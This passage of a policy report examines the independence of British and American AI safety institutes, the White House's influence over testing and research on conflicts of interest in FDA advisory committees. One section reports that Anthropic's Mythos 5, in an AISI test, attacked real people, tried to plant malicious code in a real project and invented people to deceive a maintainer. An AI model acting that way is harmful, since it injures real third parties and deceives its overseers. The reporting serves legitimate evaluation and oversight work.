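The institute then reports its findings to the company and decides what to publish. In its 2024 account of its methods, AISI said it would publish selected results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Companies have good reasons to review a draft first, because it might give criminals a working attack or competitors a trade secret. But a right to remove secrets could also let a company remove embarrassing findings, depending on how the agreement defines a secret.

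Outsiders don't know whether AISI's agreements let companies comment on drafts, remove material or delay publication. Britain could publish these terms, including how long companies have to comment and what they may remove, without revealing anything about a model.

Some companies also provide computing services. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI and will use AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury is contributing £100 million, so the companies' contribution could be twice as large at face value. The credits probably cost the companies less than that, and the lab can spend them only on the donors' models. If it builds its detection tools around those models, it will face a large bill or an expensive redesign when the credits run out.

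### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Until September 2026, AISI had privileged access to Mythos, Anthropic's family of models for cybersecurity and life sciences. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and its sister model, Fable, before release.

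On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received it, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. Its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), said only that a set of American organisations had the model and that the company was working with the US government to give others access "as quickly as possible".

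The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" and noted that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Officials were more worried in private. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

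A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official explained, "Because they're American companies," and said the policy applied to every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment but appeared to have complied. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model.

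The White House's request doesn't fully explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. AISI tested Astra that same week, and it had tested Mythos 5, the version before 5.1, even though Anthropic had limited that model to American organisations too. The White House may have made its request between the two Mythos launches, or American officials may have finished with Astra sooner.

Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for withholding the next version. In August AISI had disclosed that Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test, and Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations while it tightened security. It might have acted out of caution, or even annoyance. But nobody has produced evidence of retaliation, and the White House's request would have been a sufficient reason.

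On 12 October Narayan said that AISI would keep its early access after all. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but added that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What a refusal costs

Other ways of studying a withheld model are much worse than early access. AISI could test Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 and which Anthropic released more widely. But Fable blocks some work that Mythos allows, so testing it could easily understate what the model can do. AISI also has a cooperation agreement with the American centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the American government would presumably decide how much information to share.

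Institutes can test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download and run them. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only open models would learn about many dangers months after companies released closed models that posed them.

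When a company stops cooperating with a safety institute, it loses less than the institute does. It gets some bad press and misses the chance to learn about weaknesses from skilled outsiders, but it can still launch its model. Suppose an institute tests 12 unreleased models a year, four from each of three developers. If one developer stops cooperating, the institute loses a third of this work, while the developer loses one of several outside testers. Institute staff know this when they are about to publish a harsh report, even if no one threatens them.

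Companies have reasons to keep cooperating. They can tell customers that government experts tested their models, and refusing might encourage Parliament to make testing compulsory. The Next Web quoted Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should require testing.

A British law against selling untested models in Britain would put pressure on companies that want British customers, but it would do little about a model that the United States won't let its companies share abroad. The EU has its own AI law but has not gained quick access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which lacks the AI Office's enforcement powers, began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks, by which time Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. Compulsory testing would therefore make AISI less dependent on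 companies' goodwill but leave it dependent on the American government. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, went further and called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

### The American centre and the White House

CAISSI doesn't have AISI's problem of foreign interference, but it is under closer political control. In November 2026, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there.

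*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), an earlier and more detailed Reuters article, relayed a report by The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House. The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, co-chair of the president's science council, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. This is consistent with the later account, but both rely on unnamed officials and neither includes a written order.

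If the accounts are correct, a few people now have a great deal of control over American advice on AI risk. Kratsios's council is preparing its own report on the subject, and Cairncross runs the office that asked companies to keep models from AISI. Both work for a president who wants American companies to lead the world in AI. A finding that a leading American model is unsafe would be awkward for them, even if neither had a financial tie to its developer.

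The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it mentioned the president's new AI task force and the science council's report, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI", its abbreviation for super intelligence.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A centre with $10 million a year badly needs a powerful supporter, but anyone able to increase its budget could also cut it. Collin Burns's removal in April has already shown the staff how quickly they could lose their jobs.

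The centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August, when members of Congress began asking why. That was after Lutnick's reported invitation to the two White House officials, but before the Associated Press learned of the informal reporting line. The timing is consistent with political control but doesn't prove it, because staff departures and the lack of a permanent director could also have slowed publication.

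Company influence is another possibility, but the public evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want a capable government tester, or it may prefer voluntary testing to binding rules. In either case, it would have little reason to want the centre silent, since published tests could help it show that its models are safe.

AISI's move towards the prime minister's office carries some of the same risks. The main difference is that a minister announced AISI's move in Parliament, where members could question it, while the public learned of CAISSI's arrangement from anonymous officials. An informal reporting line is especially hard to oversee because outsiders don't know who can change a finding.

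### What the institutes publish

AISI was cautious about naming companies in its early publications. When it released its first test results in May 2024, it identified five models only by colour, so readers could see that some were easy to misuse but not who had made them. It has since named models in many of its reports, including some that were unflattering to companies that had given it access to the models.

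AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview supported only part of what Anthropic had said about the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reports that AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic had suggested that the model was too dangerous for public release. Such a claim can benefit a developer by making its product sound powerful, so an institute eager to please Anthropic might have endorsed it.

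That summer, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI published its *Incident Report* a week later. Ticong counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, which had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI itself had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the disclosure embarrassed the institute as well as Anthropic.

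In October, seven weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement, AISI (2026) published a further investigation of Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes experiments that recreated the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, but the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

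This is good evidence that AISI will criticise a company whose cooperation it needs. But the incident was already public by October, and Anthropic had analysed it too, so AISI would have achieved little by staying silent. A damaging result that only AISI and the developer knew about would be a better test of its independence.

Missing results are harder to interpret. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's model Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. AISI may not have looked for that problem, since it concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Even if it had found the problem, it could not have stopped the release.

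AISI could make missing or delayed results easier to spot by listing every model it tests, with the dates when it received the model, sent its findings to the developer and published them. Researchers could then compare its reports on models borrowed from companies with its reports on open-weight models, which it can test without a company's permission. If reports on borrowed models regularly took months longer or left out more, that would suggest AISI depends on the companies, although protecting genuine secrets might explain some of the delay.

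In its 2025 AI plan, the White House told the American centre to evaluate Chinese models. That autumn the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American ones in performance and security. The White House had chosen the subject and the conclusion suited it, though the findings may well be right, and others can check them because DeepSeek's weights are open. Unless the centre publishes similar evaluations of American models, outsiders can't tell whether it would be as frank about them.

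## Do outside ties change advice? The measured evidence

To measure whether an outside tie changes advice, researchers need to know what each adviser recommended, which advisers had ties, and what similar people without ties recommended on the same question. American drug committees have kept such records for decades. Studies of these committees suggest that most ties have little or no effect, but that the closest ties to a single company may have a large effect. Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of an AI advisory body, and the research on AI policy consists mainly of interviews and comparisons of texts.

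### Why AI advice is hard to measure

AI councils usually publish one agreed text and keep most early drafts private. The UN panel's 40 members signed a single report, so a reader can't tell who wanted a stronger warning and who wanted a weaker one. In the red-lines dispute, two members of the EU's expert group described who had objected, but did not give a tally of all 52 members' views.

Comparison groups are scarce too. Trump's science council has one university scientist, and no second council with different members answers the same questions. AI councils also produce few reports, while American drug committees held 221 meetings in four years. A forecast about dangerous models may take years to prove right or wrong, so it is hard to tell a biased adviser from one with better foresight.

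### Recorded votes on new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves US medicines, consults committees of outside experts about some drugs. Members vote in public, usually in panels of 11 to 13, and an official reads out their relevant financial ties at the start. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote but usually does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that a year after the vote the agency had approved 127 of the 149 new drugs that committees supported and 8 of the 66 they opposed. The votes may not have caused those decisions, since the agency's own scientists study the same trials.

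Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of all 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting member or consultant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings. They could analyse votes at 76 meetings about specific drugs, and chose one yes-or-no question from each. Whoever entered the votes could not see which members had ties.

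Panels where a larger share of members had outside ties were no more likely to support a drug. In panels that disagreed, however, members with any tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one. For example, if half of the members without ties voted yes, about 55% of those with ties would.

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but no result changed. The figure of 31 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because up to half of these votes were unanimously in favour. Removing two members from a 12–0 vote cuts the margin from 12 to 10, whatever their reasons for voting yes.

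The researchers also found that members with ties to a rival company were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, although its approval would presumably hurt the rival. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings were available to test this. The researchers suggested that either kind of tie might reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry. If so, that attitude would explain both the ties and the votes, and members would vote much the same way if they gave up their ties.

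Averages can also hide individual cases in which ties probably mattered. When a panel considered the risks of three painkillers in 2005, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market. This meeting fell outside the main study's period. In a later review of three cancer immunotherapies, one of six panel outcomes would have been different without the conflicted members, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

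### Ties to one company and ties to several

Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She estimated how much each kind of tie changed the odds that a member would vote in favour of the sponsor, the company whose drug the panel was reviewing.

- Members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of members with no ties.
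- Members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.
- Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds.

Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks only for the sponsor were also more likely to vote in its favour, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties.

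Exclusive ties might matter more for several reasons, one of which is money. An expert who earns $20,000 a year from the sponsor and nothing from its rivals could lose all of that income by losing one client. An expert who earns $5,000 from each of four competing companies has less at stake in any one vote, and a decision that hurts one client may help another.

Familiarity could have the same effect. Someone on a company's advisory board meets its scientists regularly and may have helped plan the research the panel is judging. Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict some loyalty from that relationship even if the board paid nothing.

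Or the company may invite experts who already believe in its drug. Pham-Kanter's data can't separate these explanations because nobody assigned the ties at random, but the right response depends on which is true. Making members resign from the company's board would remove the payment but wouldn't change a belief they held before they joined.

The difference between exclusive and shared ties is also less certain than the headline results suggest. An effect that passes a statistical test can be close in size to one that fails it, and the published p-values imply that chance could easily account for the gap between 1.49 and 1.16. The advisory-board estimate stands out much more clearly. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* reports that the researcher, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, told a conference that an advisory-board seat or an ownership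 stake raised the chance of a yes vote from 50% to 85%.

### What two votes can change

If a member without ties has a 52% chance of voting yes, the odds are 52 to 48, or about 1.08. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.49 for exclusive ties to the sponsor gives about 1.61, a 62% chance. A panel of 12 with two such members would therefore cast about 0.2 more yes votes on average than a panel without ties, or about one extra vote for every five panels.

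Suppose a recommendation needs seven votes. The two tied members can affect the result only when the other ten are closely divided.

| Yes votes among the other ten | Chance of a recommendation if the last two have no ties | Chance if both are tied only to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 27% | 38% |
| 6 | 77% | 86% |
| 7 or more | 100% | 100% |

If every untied member votes independently with a 52% chance of a yes, the panel's chance of recommending the drug rises from 44% to 49%. If the two tied members sat on the sponsor's advisory board, that chance would rise to about 60%. Real panels are usually less evenly divided because their members have seen the same trial data. Of the 76 votes that Lurie and colleagues examined, 34 were unanimous.

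The calculation leaves out persuasion. If the tied members convince one colleague who would otherwise have voted no, the drug gains a whole vote, five times the effect of their own bias. A study that compares tied and untied members of the same panel would miss this effect. If the tied members persuaded everyone, both groups would vote alike and the study would find no effect from the ties.

Lurie and colleagues compared panels with many and few conflicted members and found no group effect of this kind, but their sample was small. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) reports that the FDA considers discussion to be each member's main contribution. Members have voted simultaneously since mid-2007, so they can no longer copy earlier votes, but they still hear one another's arguments before voting.

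### Studies that found little bias, or the opposite

Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, examined 5,719 votes on 416 drugs from 1997 to 2012 and found almost no evidence that conflicts of interest affected how members voted. They counted one decision per member on each drug. They criticised Pham-Kanter for counting every question, because some meetings had one vote and others as many as 17, so a few meetings with many votes could have driven her main result.

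Golec and Cooper also compared members with the FDA. Members with conflicts of interest were around 40% less likely than others to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug. This may show better judgement, but only if the FDA was right. As the researchers acknowledge, if drug companies had also influenced the FDA, its officials and the members with conflicts would have agreed for the wrong reasons.

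The researchers also had affiliations. The institute that published Golec and Cooper had a lawyer from the drug company Pfizer among its overseers. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. Other researchers can check both teams' work against public transcripts, which is a good reason to give the affiliations little weight here.

In 2007 Congress restricted waivers for conflicted members, which provided a different kind of test. Until then, between 70% and 90% of the meetings in Golec and Cooper's sample had included at least one such member, but by 2010 the share was 3%. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Riskind (2019) found that support for drugs rose after the change and the average member's expertise dropped sharply. Support should have fallen if ties had been pushing members towards approval.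 They still saw a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval.

The simplest explanation is that less expert members were easier to convince. But the FDA switched to simultaneous voting in the same year, and the drugs under review changed too, so the law may not explain the whole rise.

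Susan Moffitt studied what happened after approval to new drugs from 1986 to 2009. According to Golec and Cooper's summary of her work, drugs that had gone to an advisory committee were less likely to develop safety problems on the market, but problems were more common when the committee had included members with conflicts of interest. Biased advice could explain the second finding. It may also be that the riskiest drugs needed specialists whom companies had already hired.

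Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The pattern was far more consistent among members of the public who testify at the meetings, where speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably. Selection must explain part of this, because companies are unlikely to pay for critics to attend, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting.

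The voting studies probably all understate how much ties could affect votes if there were no rules, because researchers could measure only the ties that the FDA had allowed. The agency screens members before each meeting, and GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) recommends that it explain this screening more openly. In the early 2000s, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company.

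### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure is meant to make advisers behave better and to lead listeners to discount what they hear. A laboratory experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) challenged both assumptions.

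The volunteers were 146 students at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*. Those acting as advisers could handle six jars of money, each holding between $10.01 and $27.06, for as long as they liked without opening them. They wrote down suggested values for the other students, who saw each jar for only ten seconds before making their own estimates. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the student they advised guessed too high.

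Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed gave more inflated advice than those whose conflict stayed secret, and their partners did not discount it enough to make up the difference. Suppose a partner is estimating how much money is in a jar that holds $18. If the conflict is secret, the adviser suggests $20, and the partner trusts the figure and ends up $2 too high. If it is disclosed, the adviser suggests $24, and the partner takes off $3 to be safe and ends up $3 too high.

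In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers tested two reasons why advisers might do this. Advisers may feel less obliged to hold back once they have warned the listener, or they may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Later work by Sunita Sah and colleagues found that people trusted a conflicted adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide away from the adviser.

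Other researchers changed the experiment and found that disclosure reduced bias under some conditions. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of these studies. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned the true values afterwards and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers were working under medicine's norm of putting patients first.

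Cain and Banker reply that these experiments mostly made lying too easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so a suggestion outside it was plainly dishonest. In Church and Kuang's experiment, any listener who chose to punish a bad adviser was certain to succeed. Real advisers seldom know the right answer, and many biased ones believe what they say. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the criticism is specific enough for readers to check against the experiments' designs. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, have since reported perverse effects of disclosure even with advisers who had reputations to protect.

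As in the original experiment, bias in AI advice is hard to detect. Experts disagree so widely about how soon AI systems could help someone build a weapon that a council member could defend almost any estimate. An official can't easily tell whether an optimistic member is sincere or influenced by owning shares in a developer. But officials have advantages that the students lacked. They can ask a second expert, consult their staff and decide in private, and many deal with the same advisers for years.

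### Interviews and text comparisons in AI policy

Much of the writing on capture in AI, including *Law Proofing the Future*, argues from the conditions that make capture likely and doesn't measure its effect. These arguments are still a good reason to look for an effect.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a way for industry to influence policy, 13 identified advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned status, one of Kwak's mechanisms. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

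These numbers measure perceptions. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, so many informed people think companies do it, but the interviews can't show how often it works or whether it changed any policy. The 17 experts are also not independent observations, because they work in a small field, read the same articles and may have the same few episodes in mind.

Another approach is to compare what people ask for with what governments publish. Most of this research, which Tran and colleagues review, concerns comments on American regulations in general. Early studies found little sign that businesses had unusual influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, with better data, found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Studies that used computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules found weak associations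 at best.

Counting how often agencies cite a group's comments can mislead as a measure of that group's influence. In a recent study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record to defend in court. Counting a rule's citations of Google would therefore measure the agency's legal caution as well as Google's influence.

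Tran and colleagues traced who cited whom in comments on AI. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small group of organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations. These organisations both produce evidence and deliver it to regulators, though there is no proof that the regulators relied on it. The study excluded very short comments, most of them from individuals, and looked only at proposals that led to a government response, so it can't show whether companies stopped other proposals.

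Politics can also affect which research people cite. Furnas and colleagues studied the science used by congressional committees and think tanks aligned with each American party, and found that only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. If company-funded advisers cited different papers from other advisers, a researcher would need to rule out politics before attributing the difference to funding.

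For AI, the closest thing to a before-and-after test is Corporate Europe Observatory's comparison of two drafts of the EU's code of practice, but the campaign group chose which changes to highlight. A stronger study would list every change between drafts and have reviewers judge whom each one helped, without knowing who had asked for what.

### What carries over to AI councils

The drug studies give some support to treating ties differently according to how close and exclusive they are. An AI expert with one company's shares or a seat on its advisory board deserves more scrutiny than a professor whose department has small grants from several competitors. The heads of technology companies on Trump's science council have far larger stakes than the FDA allowed on its panels, so the drug studies can't show how strongly such stakes affect advice. There may be less need to measure that effect,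 because the company ties of members such as Jensen Huang are well known.

Pham-Kanter's result on shared ties is much less reassuring for AI. A drug committee usually judges one company's product, and a competitor may gain if the product fails. AI councils often discuss rules for the whole industry, and competitors can want the same rules. Google and Microsoft are rivals, but they asked for the same change to the EU code in identical words. An expert paid by both would have had two reasons to support the change and no client opposed to it. The two ties might cancel out again on a question such as which company's model a ministry should buy.

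The evidence on expertise applies more readily to AI. If the FDA had trouble replacing conflicted specialists in medicine, which has many thousands of researchers, a strict ban would probably sacrifice more expertise in a field as small as advanced AI. The EU's scientific panel, which excludes company employees, offers a partial test. If its technical work proves as good as that of bodies with company members, the loss of expertise from excluding them will look smaller.

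The ten-percentage-point effect does not carry over to AI bodies. It comes from yes-or-no votes on questions that the FDA wrote, after trials whose results everyone in the room could read. On an AI body, members or staff may choose the question, find the evidence and write the answer, and a tie could influence any of these steps without changing a vote. The voting studies held the agenda fixed, so they cannot test agenda-setting, the channel of influence that Wei and colleagues' experts named most often.

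Research on drug advisory committees also offers little help in judging how foundation money affects advice. The closest parallel is a patient representative who belongs to a charity with corporate donors. Kanter and Mankowitz found that 38% of FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022 included a patient or consumer representative active in a group with drug-company funding. At 11% of meetings, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes. The parallel is also limited because a drug company's wish to sell its product is easier to identify than what a foundation wants from AI policy.

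AI advisory bodies could make their advice easier to study with little extra work. If the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* logged each change reviewers requested and what the writers decided, researchers could compare how often requests from companies and civil society groups succeeded. Suppose the writers accepted 60% of companies' requests and 40% of civil society's. Companies might have had more influence, or they might have corrected more technical errors. Independent experts could distinguish these explanations by rating each request on its merits without knowing who made it.

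## What members must disclose, and who can see it

Researchers could study bias on American drug committees because an official read out members' financial ties at each meeting. Outsiders usually know much less about AI advisers. An unpaid adviser to the US government normally reports private interests on a form that only officials may read. British councils publish registers of interests, but the contents vary. One gives the exact fee a member earned, while another leaves out shares. The European Commission publishes declarations from experts who serve as individuals, but not from those who represent an organisation.

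Suppose a computer science professor joins an AI council without pay. She owns $40,000 of shares in one AI company and earns $15,000 a year consulting for another. A foundation has also given her university $300,000 for her laboratory. She doesn't receive that money herself, but it pays her doctoral students, so losing it could hurt her more than losing the consulting work.

### Two American forms

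As a special government employee in the United States, the professor would normally file Form 450, a confidential financial report. The U.S. Department of Commerce requires one every year, and officials must certify it before she takes part in deliberations. She would list her post, her shares and her consultancy, but not what each is worth, so officials could not tell a $40,000 holding from a $4 million one without asking her. She would normally leave out the grant because the money belongs to the university. Federal rules require agencies to withhold these reports from the public.

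Senior officials file a public form, 278e, which gives values in ranges. The professor's shares would appear on it as worth between $15,001 and $50,000. Christopher Phelan, for example, filed his *Public Financial Disclosure Report* as the nominee to chair the White House Council of Economic Advisers. But temporary advisers generally have to file the form only if they work more than 60 days a year at a senior rate of pay. An unpaid adviser can therefore keep AI shares private even if they are worth much more than those a salaried official has to publish.

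Publishing disclosure records lets the public ask whether officials' financial interests affect their decisions. In *Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties*, Johnson, Roberts and Shaw (2026) released nearly 3,200 records on more than 1,500 Trump appointees, which their outlet, ProPublica, had spent over a year gathering. They reported that Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, owned at least $159,000 in crypto assets when he shut down investigations into crypto companies. The records don't show why he did so, and they are incomplete, since at least a dozen officials declined to identify former clients.

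Representative members file neither form, because the ethics rules don't cover them. This works for a lobbyist whose only employer is well known. But if a council appointed the professor to speak for universities, she wouldn't have to disclose her shares or her consultancy.

### What the public knows about PCAST's members

An October 2025 order in the Federal Register lists the president's science council among the federal advisory committees that Trump continued, but it doesn't show which kind of members the council has. Trump's order founding the council, which the White House published, calls for "distinguished individuals and representatives" from outside the federal government, a phrase that could describe either kind.

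The best evidence of the current members' status is the U.S. Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Advisory Committee Charter* (2019), from Trump's first term. Under that charter, all members except the chair were unpaid special government employees. The current outside members are also unpaid and advise on the same subjects, so they probably have the same status. If so, they file confidential disclosure forms; if they are representatives, they file nothing. Either way, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang can advise the president on AI without publishing a list of their investments.

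The government has released some details about the holdings of the co-chair, David Sacks, which became a public issue because of his waivers. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) promoted a bill that would have made his financial disclosure public.

Journalists and campaigners have tried to supply the missing financial information. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) put the combined wealth of nine members at roughly $883 billion, but found no reliable figures for David Friedberg, Bob Mumgaard or John Martinis. In May the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) gave Friedberg's net worth as $1 billion. Outsiders know most about the richest members because American securities law makes directors and top executives of listed companies report their holdings in those companies. They know much less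 about members' stakes in private firms, and least about the council's only university scientist.

The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, has a list that mixes financial ties with political donations and members' opinions about AI. The list is still useful because it includes ties that a job title doesn't reveal. Google has invested in Mumgaard's fusion company, and Google's parent company has agreed to buy power from it. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, sits on the same council as Mumgaard. Larry Ellison, best known for Oracle, reportedly owns 45 million shares of Tesla.

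Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that nearly every member had "a direct financial stake" in the policies the council advises on (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*). She is right about the companies the members run, but those stakes were already known without a disclosure form. A public form would be more useful for revealing investments unrelated to a member's best-known company.

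### An audit of the drug committees

The FDA has one of the most developed systems for checking advisers, so it gives an idea of what AI councils could achieve. In March 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported on how the FDA had screened members for its 17 most recent meetings on opioids and other painkillers, held between June 2018 and May 2025.

Before a meeting, FDA committee members fill in a more detailed form than Form 450. They report grants and contracts as well as investments, and any relationships that could make them look partial. Staff then exclude anyone with a conflict, unless they decide the committee needs that person's expertise.

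| Committees | Meetings | Invitations to members | Recusals | Financial waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids, June 2018 to May 2025 | 17 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Other drug committees, June 2018 to September 2024 | 107 | 2,566 | 123 (4.8%) | 51 (2.0%) |
| Cancer drugs only (included in the row above) | 26 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |

The recusals include voluntary withdrawals. The numbers may be low because few experts had conflicts, because the FDA avoided inviting those who did, or because some members left things off their forms. The audit doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, because the auditors worked from meeting records, annual reports and interviews and did not investigate members' finances. FDA staff don't check the forms against other sources either. They told the auditors that they considered such sources unreliable or not directly relevant.

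The one waiver for the opioid committees shows how much the public can learn when a rule requires disclosure. The member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two companies that competed with the drug's maker. The FDA published the waiver before the meeting, explained that it needed the member's expertise, and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. By law, the FDA must publish the type, nature and size of such an interest at least 15 days before the meeting.

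The FDA also let members take part seven times despite an "appearance issue", such as a close relationship with one of the companies involved. It published nothing comparable about these decisions because, according to its officials, federal ethics regulations generally forbid it. The public could therefore read details of one member's modest shareholding, but not of the seven cases in which the agency thought someone might question a member's impartiality.

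The auditors' main complaint was that outsiders can't see how the FDA decides what counts as a financial conflict. The agency used to publish a ten-step method but withdrew it in 2019 to update it. A 2012 law requires new guidance, but as of March 2026 the FDA had not published a draft. The auditors recommended that it set a deadline, post the method it uses in the meantime, and do the same for guest speakers. The FDA's parent department generally agreed.

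Guest speakers are a particular weak point because those with a conflict of interest can present evidence to a committee without a formal waiver. Of the 22 who spoke at the opioid meetings, 15 made statements about their financial interests, such as consulting fees from drug companies. Even so, these committees are far more open than any AI council, since they publish transcripts and count their recusals. If an AI council copied only the FDA's forms, the public still wouldn't know how officials used them.

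### Two British registers

The Council for Science and Technology advises the prime minister. Its members must declare any personal, political or business interest that could influence their judgement, or could seem to, according to the Council for Science and Technology's *CST register of members' interests* (2011), which it last updated in September 2026. The register covers ties of several kinds, as a December 2024 copy from the Council for Science and Technology shows:

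- **Fees.** Lord Browne, a former co-chair, reported $212,218 a year from Bahrain's state oil and gas holding company, plus a fee for each meeting.
- **Shares.** Andrew Morris, a professor of medicine, was a "minor shareholder" in a data company, with no value given.
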